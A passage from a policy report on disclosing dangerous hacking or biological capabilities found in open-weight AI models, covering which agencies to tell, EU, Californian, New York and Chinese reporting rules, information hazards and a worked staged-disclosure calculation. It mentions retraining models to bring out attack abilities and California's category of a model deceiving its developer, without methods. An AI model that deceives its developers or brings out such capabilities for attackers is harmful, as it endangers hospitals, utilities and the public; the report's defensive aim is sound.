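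There is also a good case for telling more than one body, because any one may be slow, short of staff or under new management. If two agencies each have a 60% chance of acting within a week, independently of each other, telling both raises the chance that at least one acts from 60% to 84%. If each also has a 5% chance of leaking, the chance of a leak rises from 5% to just under 10%. The extra risk of a leak is worth taking for most findings about open hacking models, because other people are likely to notice them soon anyway, but it may not be for a biological method that nobody else has thought of.

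O'Brien and colleagues describe their coordinator as a minimum, not the only channel, and agencies and companies would add their own arrangements. Until the coordinator exists, a finder can do some of its work by sending the same short report to two bodies, giving it a reference number and telling each body who else has it. Otherwise each may assume that the other is dealing with the report and do nothing.

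### Could an intelligence agency keep the finding to itself?

Intelligence officials are unusually prominent among the possible recipients. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the SI Force, the NSA decides which models the June order covers, and the NCSC is part of GCHQ. Some of these organisations also break into foreign networks, so they might want to use a new hacking capability themselves and keep it secret from others.

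The US government has a procedure for a similar choice about software flaws. When an agency discovers a flaw that nobody else seems to know about, it can tell the vendor or keep the flaw for spying. Under the vulnerabilities equities process, officials from intelligence, defence and civilian agencies decide together. They weigh how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much intelligence it could yield and how disclosure would affect companies and allies. The process's charter, which the White House published in November 2017, favours disclosure in most cases, but the NSA provides the secretariat, and agreements with foreign governments or private suppliers can limit what the officials may disclose. GCHQ published a similar process in 2018.

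An earlier case shows the danger. The NSA had reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before it lost control of the attack code, EternalBlue. The agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the code in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Many organisations had still not installed the patch. They might have been safer if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw years earlier.

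An agency has less to gain from keeping a dangerous capability secret when the weights are public, because its rivals can download the model and use the same capability. It could still benefit from concealing that the capability exists, how to bring it out, and any flaws found by using it. The equities process covers only the flaws. No comparable procedure forces officials to weigh defenders' interests before concealing that a public model can do something dangerous.

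On 2 December the NSA responded to disclosures it had received in confidence by telling everyone to upgrade, which is some evidence against the worry. But this was an easy case, because the weaknesses threatened the government's own systems and other mathematicians might have found them soon. An agency would find it harder to give up a capability that worked mainly against foreign networks.

An intelligence agency can delay a warning that only it has received. A finder can reduce this risk by always telling a civilian evaluator, such as CAISI or UK AISI, as well, and by giving every recipient the same end date for secrecy. The agency can't easily suppress a warning that a civilian evaluator is already checking.

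### Where to send each kind of finding

A cyber finding should usually go first to an evaluator, unless someone is already attacking or the model breaks a particular product. In those cases, the people who can stop the attack or fix the product need to know before anyone finishes testing the model. Someone with a biological finding should contact one evaluator and hold back the method until the evaluator's biosecurity staff have arranged a secure way to receive it. The staff and the finder can then decide which health officials and laboratories to bring in.

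A single finding can involve more than one danger, such as when the same retraining makes a model dangerous at both hacking and pathogen design. The finder should split such a finding into two reports before it leaves the evaluator, because CISA and the NCSC exist to spread warnings widely and their staff don't need the biological details.

A finder outside the United States and Britain can tell their own country's cyber agency and, if there is one, its AI institute.

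| Finding | Tell first | Tell next | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model is generally good at hacking | CAISI or UK AISI | CISA or the NCSC, once a second team has reproduced the result | A named contact, and a date for deciding on an alert |
| A model reliably breaks one product | The product's maker, or CERT/CC if it does not reply | CISA or the NCSC, then an evaluator | A repair before publication |
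| Someone is already using the model in attacks | CISA or the NCSC, and the victims if known | An evaluator | Immediate help for the targets |
| A model gives serious help with a pathogen | UK AISI or CAISI, without the method | Health and biosecurity officials whom the evaluator and finder choose together | A secure way to send the evidence |
| The same model is dangerous in both fields | One evaluator, as lead | Cyber agencies with the cyber report only; biosecurity officials with the biological report only | One reference number for both reports |
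| A US company finds something of national importance in its own model | CAISI and the SI Force | CISA | Agreement on what the government and company will publish |

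## Reporting duties, voluntary commitments and legal protection

A university team that finds a dangerous capability in someone else's published weights generally has no legal duty to tell anyone, at least under the AI laws of the European Union, California and New York. Those laws require developers to report, and mostly only after something has gone wrong. The team can still choose to report, so the developer's promises and the protections for people who report also matter.

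### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this group if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add others. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A dangerous capability that nobody has used does not count as a serious incident, because an incident is serious only if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

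The EU's Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, goes further. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time of release, explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. If the signatory later has good reason to think something has materially undermined that explanation, it must update the report and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of completing it. The Code lists improved testing methods as one example of what could undermine the explanation. If a signatory learned that a few days of further training gave its general-purpose model a serious hacking ability, it would probably have to update the report.

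Of these rules, this comes closest to a duty to report a capability, but it is a slow way to warn anyone. The developer only has to finish the update within a reasonable time, and the Code does not require the AI Office to warn defenders such as hospitals or water companies.

The Code sets firmer deadlines for serious incidents. Developers must send a first report within two days if critical infrastructure is badly disrupted, and within 10 days if someone dies. The deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved, which may never happen if people run the weights on their own computers.

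A panel of independent scientists can also send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, even if the model has harmed nobody. A finder cannot issue an alert but can give evidence to the AI Office and ask it to involve the panel. The Commission can then demand information, test the model and require the developer to restrict or recall it, though a recall would not remove existing copies.

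The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they have systemic risk. The Code has a larger gap because Meta refused to sign it in July 2025 and no major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. These companies must still follow the Act if they offer systemic-risk models in the EU, but they have not promised to update a Model Report.

### California and New York

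California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, a developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to the weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model, and a person dies or is injured;
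- the model deceives its developer outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the last can occur before anyone is hurt, and it concerns how the model behaves towards its developer, not what it could help an attacker do. This omission is strange because the law's opening findings say that reporting will help the government respond if dangerous "advanced capabilities emerge".

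California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out much of the danger from open weights. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Such an incident counts if the model gave expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang directed a model like Kimi K3 to shut down dozens of hospitals, the developer might not have to report it, no matter how many patients died.

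The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter used, per token. Many large open models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. One that uses 40 billion and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 7 × 10^24 operations, so a model can be among the best open ones at hacking and still fall below both thresholds. In California, the developer's own later training counts towards the total, but a university team does not become a "frontier developer" by retraining a model for a few days.

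SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to copy and modify. But its rule on unauthorised changes to the weights will rarely apply to open models, because their developers usually give everyone permission to change them.

New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill text published by the New York State Senate uses the same definitions. The act's deadline is much shorter, and starts once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The act does not apply to New York's accredited universities when they do academic research on AI models.

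| Rule | Deadline for reporting an incident | Recipient | Does a dangerous capability alone require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Yes, if it undermines the Model Report |
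| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public authority in the 24-hour case | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | New office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable public authority in the 24-hour case | No |

In a December 2025 memo, New York's governor said that a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unrelated party could describe the limits of what it knew (quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). She evidently expected developers to report some incidents involving modified copies, and they should.

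Both states also let members of the public report critical safety incidents. Officials may review these reports but don't have to. The form must ask for the date of the incident and why it counts as a critical safety incident. A finder with only a test result could not answer those questions. Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but a report about a capability might not get that protection, so a finder should leave sensitive details out of the form.

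SB 53 can still help a finder indirectly. Developers must publish a way for people to contact them and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that learned its model had a serious biological capability would therefore risk violating the law if it kept telling customers that the model had none. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. If the framework includes a promise to warn the government about capabilities found after release, a developer that breaks the promise could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

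These laws may change. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that both could be prime targets for a federal challenge, because President Trump has told agencies to oppose state AI laws they consider too burdensome. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that Illinois has adopted a similar framework, and urges California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. California must review each year which models and developers its law covers, but that review does not include the definition of an incident. Expanding that definition to include serious capabilities discovered after release would do more for early warning than shortening the deadline.

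### What developers have promised

Safety frameworks mostly govern the decision to release a model. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, is typical. If Meta judges that a model could uniquely enable one of the catastrophes it lists, it stops development. If the model would significantly help but not fully enable one, Meta holds back the release until it has reduced the risk. Meta can't take either step after people have downloaded the weights.

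Moonshot's aim of not extending the frontier of hacking ability also applies to its releases. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the safety measures. The filtered model still beat its predecessor, so Moonshot was willing to publish a better hacking model than its last one, and a finder cannot assume that the policy keeps dangerous capabilities out of its weights.

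The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, come closer to a promise to warn. Signatories agreed that when details are too sensitive to publish, they would share them "as appropriate" with trusted recipients, including their home governments. Meta, Mistral and Z.ai signed. Z.ai's home government is China's, so the company could keep this promise without telling anyone abroad. The phrase "as appropriate" also gives every signatory wide discretion to say nothing.

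The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced a more specific agreement in March 2025. Its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", meaning capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement covers a dangerous capability before anyone misuses it, unlike most of the laws. If Anthropic discovered a new way to bring out a biological capability in an open model, it could tell Google and Meta through the agreement, and they could check their own models.

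The agreement is much less useful for warning other defenders, because its members are all AI companies. They did not include the developers of the strongest Chinese open models. Someone outside those companies who finds a dangerous capability could still ask a member to circulate a report, preferably after telling an evaluator.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump used his social network, Truth Social, to publish a two-page agreement with six AI companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. 新京报's *加强对前沿人工智能模型的安全管控 美国多家科技企业签署协议* (2026) gives its full title as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Some news stories refer to the same document by only one half of this title.

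Mascellino (2026) describes four layers of controls in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The company monitors its models' capabilities, including those relevant to cyber, biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An outside auditor assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers. An auditor who discovered a dangerous capability would therefore report it to the company's directors, but none of the four layers requires anyone to tell the government or defenders.

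The accord also has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. In early December the companies accepted their first deadlines, none of which concerns reporting a finding. They are to set up the internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, then have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a board review by that date, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

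US officials nevertheless invoke the accord when they discuss disclosure. According to Caputo and colleagues, SI Force chair Jay Clayton said in his December statement on the encryption weaknesses that companies must act responsibly "as they committed" in the accord. By consulting the government over that disclosure, OpenAI and Anthropic did more than the four layers call for. Their example may lead people to expect the same of other signatories, but a finder outside those companies should not rely on that expectation.

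### What protects someone who reports

The main American legal protection for sharing cyber information is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is separate from the agency with the same initials, CISA. The law protects companies from lawsuits when they share "cyber threat indicators" in the ways it prescribes, such as by removing irrelevant personal information first. It also exempts them from antitrust law when they exchange indicators with each other. The government must keep what it receives out of public-records releases and generally can't use it to regulate the company that sent it.

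The protection is temporary, and Congress has let the law that provides it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). A stopgap measure keeps the law in force until 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want it extended to 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). A long-term renewal has stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists on adding a provision about speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

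Even when the law is in force, it covers only part of what a finder may want to share. A cyber threat indicator can be a vulnerability, a method of exploiting one or a sign of an attack. As with Gold Eagle, flaws found with an open model would qualify, but evidence that the model is unusually good at finding them fits much less well. A biological finding does not fit at all. A company with both flaws and evidence of the model's capability could send the flaws as indicators and ask its lawyers about the rest.

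Outside researchers face less risk under anti-hacking laws when the weights are open, because they can run the model on their own computers. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has also told prosecutors not to bring federal hacking charges over good-faith security research. This policy binds only federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue. It also would not protect a researcher who demonstrated a dangerous capability by attacking a working water plant.

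Contracts can still cause trouble for testers, because many open models have licences that forbid harmful uses, and some licences do not clearly exempt testing. The EU's Code gives better protection, because signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow its rules for responsible testing and disclosure. A signatory normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, but it can ask for longer if publishing would materially increase the risk. The Code does not bind developers that have not signed it.

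Confidentiality is less certain for anyone who reports to CAISI. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the evaluator is now officially called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the White House recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. A finder should ask in advance whether a report will also go to that office.

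Employees of developers have the strongest protection, at least in California. SB 53 covers staff who assess or manage critical safety risks, and forbids a frontier developer to punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a danger. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if no harm has occurred yet. So an employee may be protected when reporting a capability that the company has no duty to report.

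The whistleblower rules also cover more models than the incident rules. They apply to any of the company's general-purpose models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give employees who use it monthly updates.

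The protection covers only reports about the employer's own activities, so an Anthropic employee who reported a danger in Z.ai's model would not be covered. It also doesn't cover someone who goes straight to a journalist or water company, although other laws might. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, but a developer can discover a dangerous capability without having broken any rule.

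### Developers based in China

Since September 2021, a Chinese rule has required any company that learns of a vulnerability in its own network product to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The ministry's system passes reports to the police and to China's national cyber-response team. The rule also forbids anyone to give details of an unpublished vulnerability to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

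The two-day rule probably does not require Z.ai to report what GLM-5.3 can do, because a model's general skill at hacking is not a vulnerability in a network product. The ban on telling foreigners matters more. If Z.ai used the model to find a serious flaw in an American company's firewall, it could legally tell the company but could not send the details to CISA or CERT/CC before publication, even if the company ignored the report and thousands of hospitals used the firewall.

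Chinese companies also have reason to tell their own government first. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business privately reported a very serious flaw in Log4j, free software used around the world, to the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly told it about the flaw. Log4j was not Alibaba's product, so developers can't safely assume that the ministry expects to hear only about flaws in their own software.

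China's draft export controls of October 2026 could make it harder to warn foreign governments and defenders. According to ChinaTechNews, the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict exports of tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. Exporting restricted technology normally requires a licence. It is unclear whether publishing a general-purpose model with these skills would count as an export. If so, the rules might prevent the release of some dangerous weights, which would help foreign defenders more than a later warning could. But if the developer published anyway, it might need permission to send foreigners the tools or prompts that showed what the model could do. A plain statement that defenders should expect a certain kind of attack seems less likely to need a licence, but Chinese lawyers should check the final rules.

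Anything a foreign finder tells a Chinese developer may reach the Chinese government. The developer is still worth telling because it may be preparing another release. The finder can say which model has the capability and how dangerous the capability seems, but withhold details of specific flaws in other companies' products until those companies have fixed them.

### One finding under all the rules

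In the earlier example, a university team's retrained open-weight model could attack water companies' controllers. Suppose the developer is a large American company whose model is above both thresholds, and that it has signed the Code and the White House Accord and belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. The team tells the developer. Some months later, a criminal uses the model to wreck a city's water plant, and three people die.

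| Rule or promise | When the developer learns of the finding | When it learns that its model was used in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No report | Report to the AI Office without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably update the Model Report | First report within 2 days |
| California and New York | No report | Probably no report, because a person directed the attack |
| Frontier Model Forum | Share with the other members | Share with the other members |
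| White House Accord | Check and improve internal controls | The same |
| China's 2021 rule | No report by the developer; if the controller's maker is Chinese, it must report the flaw within 2 days of learning of it | The same |

The EU entries assume that the model is on the EU market and that the Act covers the attack. If the same attack killed 60 people, the result in California and New York would probably not change, because the criminal would still have directed it. If the model had attacked without meaningful human supervision, 60 deaths would make the attack reportable in those states, but three probably would not, unless property damage exceeded $1 billion.

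Suppose the developer is a small Chinese company that has signed no voluntary commitments and whose model is below both thresholds. Unless the Commission designates the model as a systemic risk, none of the Western rules in the table requires the company to report the finding. China's rule does not clearly require a report either. The team itself would have to warn the controller's maker and an evaluator, and it should do so without waiting for the developer to reply.

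## Whether a warning helps attackers

Attackers learn nothing from a private report to a manufacturer and an evaluator unless it leaks. A public warning reaches attackers and defenders at the same time, and some attackers will act on it faster than defenders. The harm depends mostly on what the warning contains and how many attackers already knew it.

### What a warning can give away

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information. Three of the types it describes apply to warnings about open weights. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that helps someone even without the details. For example, showing that a nuclear bomb was possible made others more likely to try to build one. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something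 that people could already have found. An attacker has to search through many ways of doing harm to find the best one, and a warning can shorten that search.

The earlier example of the university team whose retrained model could attack water companies' controllers shows how these types apply.

| What the warning reveals | Type of hazard | In the example | What an attacker saves |
|---|---|---|---|
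| The capability exists | Idea or attention | This model can learn to attack industrial controllers | Testing models that can't |
| How to bring it out | Data, or idea if a hint is enough | The team's training data and software | Weeks of experiments |
| Which targets are weak | Attention, or data if it describes the flaw | The make of controller and who uses it | Searching for a victim |

A warning need not reveal all of this to everyone. A water company needs to know that its controller is at risk, but not how to retrain the model. During the dispute over H5N1 bird flu experiments, advisers to the US government similarly asked scientists to publish their conclusions without the methods.

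### Whether news of the capability is enough

News that an open model has a dangerous capability is more useful to an attacker than similar news about a closed one, because anyone can download open weights and test the claim the same day. It is especially useful if an ordinary prompt is enough to bring the capability out.

The reaction to Mythos shows how quickly people test such claims. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and described some of the flaws it had found. Ten days later Semgrep published its attempts to find two of them with other models. *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos* reports that in Fort's test, one of the open-weight models that recognised the FreeBSD error used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that the testers showed the models the relevant code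 and told them what kind of flaw to look for. An attacker who knew only that Mythos could find flaws would not have had this guidance.

News of a capability may also matter less than a finder fears, because capable attackers test models and probe targets without waiting for an announcement. GreyNoise's *The Internet Changes Before the Advisory Drops* describes 103 days in which the company monitored activity aimed at network hardware from 18 manufacturers. It detected 104 surges, 68 of which came before the same manufacturer disclosed a flaw, typically by 11 days. Eight surges preceded Cisco's disclosure of one flaw of the highest possible severity, the earliest by 39 days. GreyNoise matched surges to manufacturers, not to particular flaws, so some of the attackers may have been after something other than the flaw later disclosed. Still, groups like these probably learn little from a notice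 that an open model is good at hacking, and the notice is more useful to people who had not thought of trying.

Trying to hide a dangerous capability can backfire. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt at suppression may infer that the secret is valuable. He cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. If a government asked Hugging Face to remove a popular model without giving a reason, thousands of people would still have copies, and some would look for the reason.

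### What happens when a software flaw becomes public

Nobody has measured how attackers respond to warnings about AI capabilities, but several studies have measured how they respond to software disclosures. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) used records of programs downloaded to 11 million computers running Symantec's security software. Once a flaw had become public and Symantec could recognise the malicious files that exploited it, Bilge and Dumitras searched the older records for those files and found attacks that nobody had noticed at the time.

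"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of data from 11 million computers, found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 not previously known to have been used this way. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and 15 of the flaws had affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of different malicious files exploiting the flaws rose by up to 100,000 times. A few attackers seem to have used most of these flaws quietly, and many others joined in once the flaws were public.

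The 100,000-fold figure is the largest increase, and it measures versions of malicious files rather than victims. An attacker can produce many versions by repackaging the same program, although Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging explains the whole increase.

A study by Ransbotham and Mitra, which they summarise on an LSE business blog, is closer to the choice a finder faces. Using 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 firms, they compared flaws that finders had published immediately with flaws first reported in private. Immediate publication made attacks start sooner and spread further among the firms, but the attacks also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same. Ransbotham and Mitra infer that defenders protected themselves faster, because attackers move on when an attack stops working. They add that publication may help less when defenders are already overburdened,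 as many were during Black October.

Publishing working attack code before a patch looks clearly worse. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports on a study of 473 exploited flaws by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute. Publishing the code early gave attackers an average head start of 47 days. It did not speed up security teams, who took longer to fix the flaw even after a patch came out. But published code also helps antivirus companies recognise attacks, so some of the extra attacks in the data may be ones that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

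It is less clear whether publicity makes software makers patch flaws faster. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response* (2016) reanalysed data on flaws from 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, makers took longer to patch public flaws, possibly because finders reported the most serious flaws privately and makers fixed those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blog concluded that patches took 35% longer when the report was private, but only 13% longer for serious flaws. The blog may have read this result backwards, because the coefficient for private reports was positive, which in the type of model it used normally means that patches arrive sooner. The model also fitted the data poorly, so it is weak evidence for either side.

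### How quickly attackers act now

By one measure, attackers no longer wait for a patch. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates that the first attack on a flaw came an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018 but one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the 2025 average at seven days before the patch.

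Figures from the security company VulnCheck are less alarming. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 884 flaws that attackers were first seen using in 2025, and found that 29% had been attacked on or before the day they were published. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) put the share at 23% of 495 flaws for the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to the first known attack was 80 days in that period, down from 120 in 2025.

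These figures are compatible because a few attacks that begin long before a patch can pull an average below zero, and the two companies study different flaws and start counting from different events. A public warning comes too late to prevent the first attacks on a large minority of the flaws that attackers use, but for most of the others it gives defenders several weeks, which they often need. According to CIS's *Security Stagflation*, Verizon's 2026 breach report found that the average time to fix a critical flaw completely had risen from 32 days to 43.

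So far, attackers have not kept up with the growing number of published flaws. People published 45% more flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but attackers used only about 200 of them within a month of publication, in line with Garrity's figures for 2024 and 2025. Attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. These counts end in June, before GLM-5.3 came out, and evidence of an attack often appears months later.

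### What the software figures leave out

All these studies concern flaws that someone could repair. In the data from the 960 firms, early publication did not increase the total number of attacks, probably because defenders fixed the flaws sooner. No patch can remove a capability from weights that have already been released, so attackers can keep using the model against new targets. Their activity may therefore rise as fast after a warning but fall more slowly.

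Researchers also can't count the attacks written with a particular model. They can count attacks on a particular flaw because those have a recognisable pattern, but a competent attack written with GLM-5.3 may look like one written with another model or by hand. So nobody can compare the number of attacks before and after the warnings about GLM-5.3 the way Bilge and Dumitras compared malicious files, and there is no comparable record for biology.

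The difference between attackers probably still applies. The few who already have a capability lose some of their advantage when defenders learn of it, while a larger group may hear about it for the first time. A public warning is a good idea when it hurts the first group more than it helps the second.

### Private, public or staged

A simple calculation, using illustrative numbers rather than data, makes this trade-off clearer. Suppose people using the model launch *A* attacks a week for *W* weeks. A private warning to selected defenders stops a share *p* of the attacks. A public warning reaches more defenders and stops a larger share *q*, but it also attracts new attackers, which multiplies the number of attacks by (1 + *k*).

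The number of successful attacks is *AW*(1 − *p*) with a private warning and *AW*(1 + *k*)(1 − *q*) with immediate publication. Immediate publication therefore leads to fewer successful attacks when (1 + *k*)(1 − *q*) is less than 1 − *p*.

Suppose there are 10 attacks a week for 12 weeks. A private warning stops 20% of them. A public warning stops 50% but doubles the number of attacks, so *k* is 1. A staged warning stays private for four weeks and then becomes public. If defenders use those four weeks to prepare, they stop 65% of later attacks instead of 50%.

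| Plan | Calculation | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Private only | 10 × 12 × 0.8 | 96 |
| Public at once | 10 × 12 × 2 × 0.5 | 120 |
| Staged, and defenders prepare | (10 × 4 × 0.8) + (10 × 8 × 2 × 0.35) | 88 |
| Staged, but defenders do not prepare | (10 × 4 × 0.8) + (10 × 8 × 2 × 0.5) | 112 |

The staged plan is the best of these, but only if defenders use the time to prepare. It prevents 32 more attacks than immediate publication, and 24 of those depend on the preparation. Waiting alone prevents the other eight, and only because publication does more harm than good with these numbers. If a public warning could have stopped 65% of attacks from the first day, immediate publication would have led to 84 successful attacks, and four weeks of waiting without preparation would have led to 88.

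O'Brien and colleagues designed their early-warning system to give defenders as much time as possible before the public learns of a dangerous capability. For open weights, a better aim is to give defenders only as much time as they will use. The finder can ask each recipient of the warning what it will finish before public disclosure. If no recipient can name anything, there is little reason to delay disclosure.

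The result is also very sensitive to *k*. Anyone could run a public benchmark on Kimi K3, so a warning about its hacking ability probably attracted few extra attackers. With *k* at zero and the other numbers unchanged, immediate publication gives only 60 successful attacks. Leaving the method out of a warning can also reduce *k*. Suppose this lowers *k* to 0.3 but makes the warning slightly less useful, so defenders stop 45% of attacks. Immediate publication then gives about 86 successful attacks, which is as good as the staged plan and needs no secrecy. This doesn't work for a capability that an ordinary prompt brings out, because there is no method to leave out.

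Biological defences usually take longer to build, so *q* may be only slightly higher than *p*. If publication raised protection from 20% to 25%, a 7% increase in attempts would cancel the benefit. A finder could easily cause an increase that small without noticing. The calculation also treats all successful attacks as equally bad, which is a poor assumption when one of them could start an epidemic.

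### When somebody else finds it first

A finder can't keep a discovery secret if other people are about to make it too. Before AI tools became common, two people seldom found the same software flaw at nearly the same time. A RAND study estimated that about 6% of flaws were found again within a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) later put the overall rate of rediscovery at 12.7%. In Android and Chrome, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

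Duplicate vulnerability reports are now much more common. Willy Tarreau, who handles security reports for the Linux kernel, said that reports had risen from two or three a week to five to ten a day, and that duplicates, which had never happened before, arrived daily (quoted in Willison, April 2026). Greg Kroah-Hartman, another kernel developer, said that duplicates arrived within the few days it took to merge a fix (greg k-h, 2026). In May, the kernel's developers started requiring people to report AI-found bugs in public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux…*.

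Some people think secrecy still has value. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, had been reported more than once, but he also pointed out that AI makes it easier to build an attack from a patch or an announcement. That makes it more important for everyone to release their patches at the same time, which takes some private coordination.

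The period in which a flaw is kept private can end suddenly, as it did with a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag. Hyunwoo Kim reported it to the kernel's maintainers on 30 April 2026. On 7 May he sent the details to the companies and projects that distribute Linux, and they agreed to keep them private for five days. His timeline, quoted in *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early* (2026), records a second agreement that he would publish at once if a third party did so first. That happened the same day, before a patch was ready. The Record's *Dirty Frag* (2026) reported that AlmaLinux and Ubuntu had released patches by 8 May.

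Nobody knows who the third party was or how they found the flaw, but they may have had a hint. In April the security company Theori had disclosed a similar flaw in the same part of Linux and said its AI tools had found others there, which it was keeping private. If that remark prompted people to look for those flaws, it was an attention hazard.

Duplicate bug reports mostly come from people who run similar tools on the same code. Similarly, people who run the same public benchmark on the same model weights probably find the same capabilities.

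The staged plan can illustrate how much protection is lost if secrecy ends early. Suppose that defenders' preparations steadily raise later protection from 50% to 65% over the four weeks, but stop when somebody else publishes.

| Weeks before the news is public | Successful attacks if defenders prepare | Successful attacks if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 120 |
| 1 | 110 | 118 |
| 2 | 101 | 116 |
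| 3 | 94 | 114 |
| 4, as planned | 88 | 112 |

If there is a one-in-four chance at the end of each week that somebody else publishes, the staged plan leads to about 97 successful attacks on average instead of 88. The private-only plan's total rises more, from 96 to an average of about 112, because the lower figure assumed 12 weeks of secrecy. With this risk, the secret would last that long only about 4% of the time.

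A finder who intends to keep a warning private should therefore still prepare for publication. Kim's agreement is worth copying because everyone knew in advance what would happen if the secret came out. Defenders should also begin with the protections they can finish in the first week, because the warning may not stay private longer than that.

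## Writing and releasing the warning

A finder should write three versions of a warning before sending any of them: a confidential report for the agency that will check the finding, a notice to the defenders who have to act, and a notice to the public. The public notice needs to be ready this early because secrecy can end on any day, as it did with Dirty Frag, and a finder who has only an hour to write the notice will probably get something wrong.

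### What each version should contain

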